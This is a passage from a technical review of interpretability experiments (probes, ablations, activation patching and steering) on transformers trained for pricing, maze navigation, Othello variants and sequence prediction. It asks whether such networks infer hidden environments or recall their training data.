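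Testing the probe on new environments is not enough to expose this. In the earlier market with one unknown number, a network that recalls its training data settles on $\alpha=6$ or $\alpha=10$ after a long history, whichever is closer to the true value. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on new markets with $\alpha$ spread evenly between 6 and 10. The network has only two states, so the best probe predicts 7 for one and 9 for the other. These predictions explain 75 per cent of the variance in $\alpha$, even though the network can represent only two markets.

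A better control compares new markets that are far from every training market but share the same nearest one. If the model recalls its training data, it should retrieve the market with $\alpha=10$ for both $\alpha=8.5$ and $\alpha=9.5$, so the probe should give the same reading in both. If the model infers $\alpha$ over the full prior, the reading should rise by about 1 from the first market to the second.

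OMGPT's training set is too dense for this control. In the main pricing problem, recalling the closest of about a million training markets would leave roughly 13 per cent of the variance in the parameters unexplained, about as much as a least-squares fit to 99 sales at widely spread prices. The control therefore needs a network trained on few markets, such as the 16 in one of the smaller OMGPT experiments.

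The network also may not use the information that the probe reads. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game between X and O. Researchers could decode whose turn it was throughout the network. They then took the direction from the average activation on X's turns to the average on O's turns, and added multiples of it at each of six layers. The output never switched from one player's moves to the other's. Random directions of the same length did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so this kind of edit could affect the computation. This direction therefore did not control whose moves the model produced, although the network may still use the turn in some other form.

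In the middle of that network, information about the turn also moved out of the directions in which activations varied most, but it remained fully decodable. A two-dimensional plot may not show such information, so OMGPT's first layer may already represent the demand type even though the t-SNE plot does not show it.

### A transformer that finds rewards in mazes

Fang and Rajan combined probes with ablation, an intervention that removes part of the computation. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer has three layers and vectors of 512 numbers. It learned the grid and tree mazes described earlier, in which every location has a random code.

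The tree mazes have up to 127 locations on seven levels, with a reward at the end of one branch. In training, the trees had branches missing at random. The test used the complete tree, which Fang and Rajan had kept out of the training set.

The researchers first examined the activations at the query, which gives the model's current location. After one step of history, the activations showed no spatial order. After 250 steps in a grid, a plot of their two main components resembled the grid, most closely in layer 2. Removing the rewards from the history made little difference. Activations for the same square in different grids also became more alike than those for different squares, despite the new codes. In the tree mazes, the activations reflected the main branches but less of the detail.

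Linear probes decoded the current square from layer 2 with a total error of less than one square over the two coordinates. They also decoded the angle from that square to the reward. However, Fang and Rajan took the 600 grid tasks for these probes from the transformer's training set, because its test set had only two reward positions. They held out a tenth of the tasks when fitting the probes, but the transformer had trained on all 600. The tree probes used the held-out complete tree.

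Fang and Rajan used ablations to test which parts of the history the decision depends on. They blocked attention from the query to every record of a chosen location, one layer at a time, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. In the grid, blocking locations near the query or near the reward in layer 2 hurt performance, while blocking locations in between had little effect. In the tree mazes, they instead let the query in the last layer attend only to selected records. The output was unaffected when the query could attend only to records of the current location, as long as those records were on the path between the root and the reward. Records off this path made the output worse.

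From these results, Fang and Rajan infer a different strategy for each task. In the grid, the model links neighbouring steps into a map, computes the angle to the reward and moves in that direction. In the tree, only six of the 127 locations, those on the path from the root to the reward, require a move to the left or right child. The model marks the records on this path, working back from the reward. At decision time, if the current location appears in a marked record, the model takes the move from that record. Otherwise, it goes back towards the root.

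They argue that neither strategy fits either standard type of reinforcement learning, model-free or model-based. A model-free learner estimates the value of each location, the reward it can expect from there, and moves towards higher values. In the grid, the probes recovered a value, but they were more accurate when it was based on straight-line distance than when it was based on the number of moves. In the tree mazes, the value was readable only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide a whole route. A model-based learner plans by working through the steps between its location and the goal. The ablations are evidence against this, as is a second analysis, in which records from the middle of the route had little influence on the output.

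The case against planning depends on when planning has to happen. Fang and Rajan looked for it in the query's own computation. But in their account of the tree mazes, the model has already linked the steps between the reward and the root while processing the history, which one could call planning in advance. Blocking one location in one layer may also have little effect if other records contain copies of the same information.

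These experiments are better evidence of how the model uses its history than of which environments it treats as possible. A model with one stored map of the grid could follow the inferred grid strategy. The complete tree is a harder test, though every training tree is a part of it. Fang and Rajan also did not change the encoded angle to see whether the model would turn, so the probes are the main evidence that the model steers by this angle.

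### Editing a location or a goal

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) ran this kind of test on a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. The model receives a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. They found a set of directions in the activations that encodes the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. When they set this bearing themselves, the model followed it over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they removed it, the moves stayed legal but the model became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

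Every training example used the same street map, and the input includes the destination, so this edit changes the goal within a known environment. It is closer to a query swap than to a change in the inferred environment.

The study also shows that a model can represent an environment well and still act badly in it. On trips much longer than those in training, 8.5 per cent of rides included an illegal move, although the researchers could decode the current intersection with 99 per cent accuracy. They traced most of these moves to a weak position signal and interference from other intersections. A similar analysis could help explain why OMGPT's prices got worse in markets outside its training range. A probe might show whether the network misjudged the market, or estimated it well but calculated the wrong price from that estimate.

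### Editing the inferred environment

The strongest example of such an edit comes from a board game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40 million games, half played under the standard rules of Othello and half under a variant. In Othello, a player flips the opponent's pieces trapped between two of their own. In the variant, only the two outermost trapped pieces flip. The model's input includes the moves but not the rules, so the rule set is a hidden environment and the moves are the history. Many openings are legal under both sets of rules.

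Chawla and colleagues first fitted probes for the posterior probability of each game and compared them with a probe that saw only the raw moves. Probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than this baseline, while those on layers 5 to 8 were about 90 per cent accurate. OMGPT's probes have no such baseline, which would show how much a regression can extract from a history alone.

The researchers then traced the game's identity to three components in layers 4 and 5. They used one set of ambiguous openings to find the direction in each component that separates the games, then steered the model along those directions on other openings. Among moves legal in exactly one game, they measured the share of the model's probability that went to standard Othello moves. This share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards standard Othello, and 0.01 when they steered towards the variant. Steering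 a similar component with its own learned direction left the share at its baseline.

The model's choice of moves therefore depends on the encoded rule set and changes in the expected direction. However, the model predicts legal moves rather than good ones. Both games were also in its training data, so the edit switches between two stored environments, which could also happen if the model were recalling that data.

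Gibson and colleagues obtained the same kind of result in a Markov-chain network already known to recall its training data. They ran the network on a sequence from chain A, but replaced the output of its second attention layer with that layer's output on a sequence from chain B. The network then predicted the next state according to chain B. A successful edit therefore shows that the network uses its representation of the environment, but not that this representation can cover environments outside the training set.

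A probe of the same network gave a clearer sign of recall. The vectors that the researchers swapped represented the posterior over the training chains, rather than how often each state had followed another. For pricing, the equivalent test would be to compare a probe for the weights of the training markets with a probe for statistics of the sales record, such as the least-squares estimate of demand.

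Language models that choose actions have responded less reliably to such edits. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers steered models' decoded beliefs about hidden variables in strategic games. They compared the resulting actions with those the models chose when the hidden variable really had the new value. The edits had a weak effect, and the changes in strategy were unreliable even when they pushed the belief towards the truth.

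### Separate directions for familiar and new tasks

One set of interventions does bear directly on the difference between recall and full inference. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* describes networks trained on data in which three common tasks made up 90 per cent and many rare tasks the rest. The tasks were to predict rolls of biased dice, Markov chains and noisy linear functions.

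The researchers suppressed one of two groups of directions in the activations. The first group separates the three common tasks. The second, which the researchers found by optimisation on data from rare tasks, is nearly perpendicular to the first. The table gives the share of the benefit from context that each edit removed. A value above 100 per cent means the predictions became worse than they would be without useful context.

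| Prediction task | First group suppressed: common tasks | First group suppressed: new tasks | Second group suppressed: common tasks | Second group suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions instead of the second group removed only 2 to 3 per cent. The networks therefore relied on different directions for familiar and new tasks, and the same network contained both methods. A network that could only recall the common tasks would have no second group of directions to support predictions on new ones.

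These are prediction tasks, but the design would also apply to pricing. A researcher could train a model on three common markets and many rare ones, then suppress each group of directions and measure the prices the model sets in new markets. If the prices depended on the second group and hardly at all on the first, recall of the common markets could not explain them. Recall of the rare markets still could, so the new markets would have to be far from those as well.

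### An edit that would test a pricing model

A researcher could also copy activations from one run of a pricing model (the donor) into another (the receiver). Copying every activation from the history positions would give the same result as swapping the histories, so the edit has to be narrower, for example limited to one layer or to the few directions that a probe identifies.

The copied activations also have to carry information about the environment, not just the answer. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) copied activations at the last position while a language model followed paths through a graph. The effect on the next predicted word was larger in later layers. Late activations at that position may already contain the prediction, so copying them could change the output without changing the inferred graph.

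Giving the two runs different queries solves this problem. In the market with one unknown number, let the donor have $\alpha=9$ and $X=1$, and let the receiver have $\alpha=7$ and $X=2$. As before, the training markets have $\alpha=6$ and $\alpha=10$. After long histories, the receiver's price would be:

| What the edit transfers | Price under full inference | Price under recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the price | 7 | 6 |
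| The donor's price | 4.5 | 5 |
| The donor's environment | 9 | 10 |

Only the last row combines the donor's market with the receiver's query.

In OMGPT's pricing problem, editing a single parameter would allow an even more specific prediction. Suppose A is 8 and B is 4, so the best price is 1. If the third entry of the query is 2, raising the third entry of $\beta$ by 0.2 should raise B by 0.4 and lower the price to 0.91. If the third entry of the query is 0, the same edit should leave the price at 1. An edit that simply pushed prices down would lower the price in both cases.

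The size of the edit also matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a test in which the edit is as large as the change that occurs naturally between two inputs. For pricing, this would be the difference between the activations for two real markets whose third entries of $\beta$ differ by 0.2. If the price changed only after a much larger edit, the edit might be forcing the output in a way that never happens when the network runs unedited.
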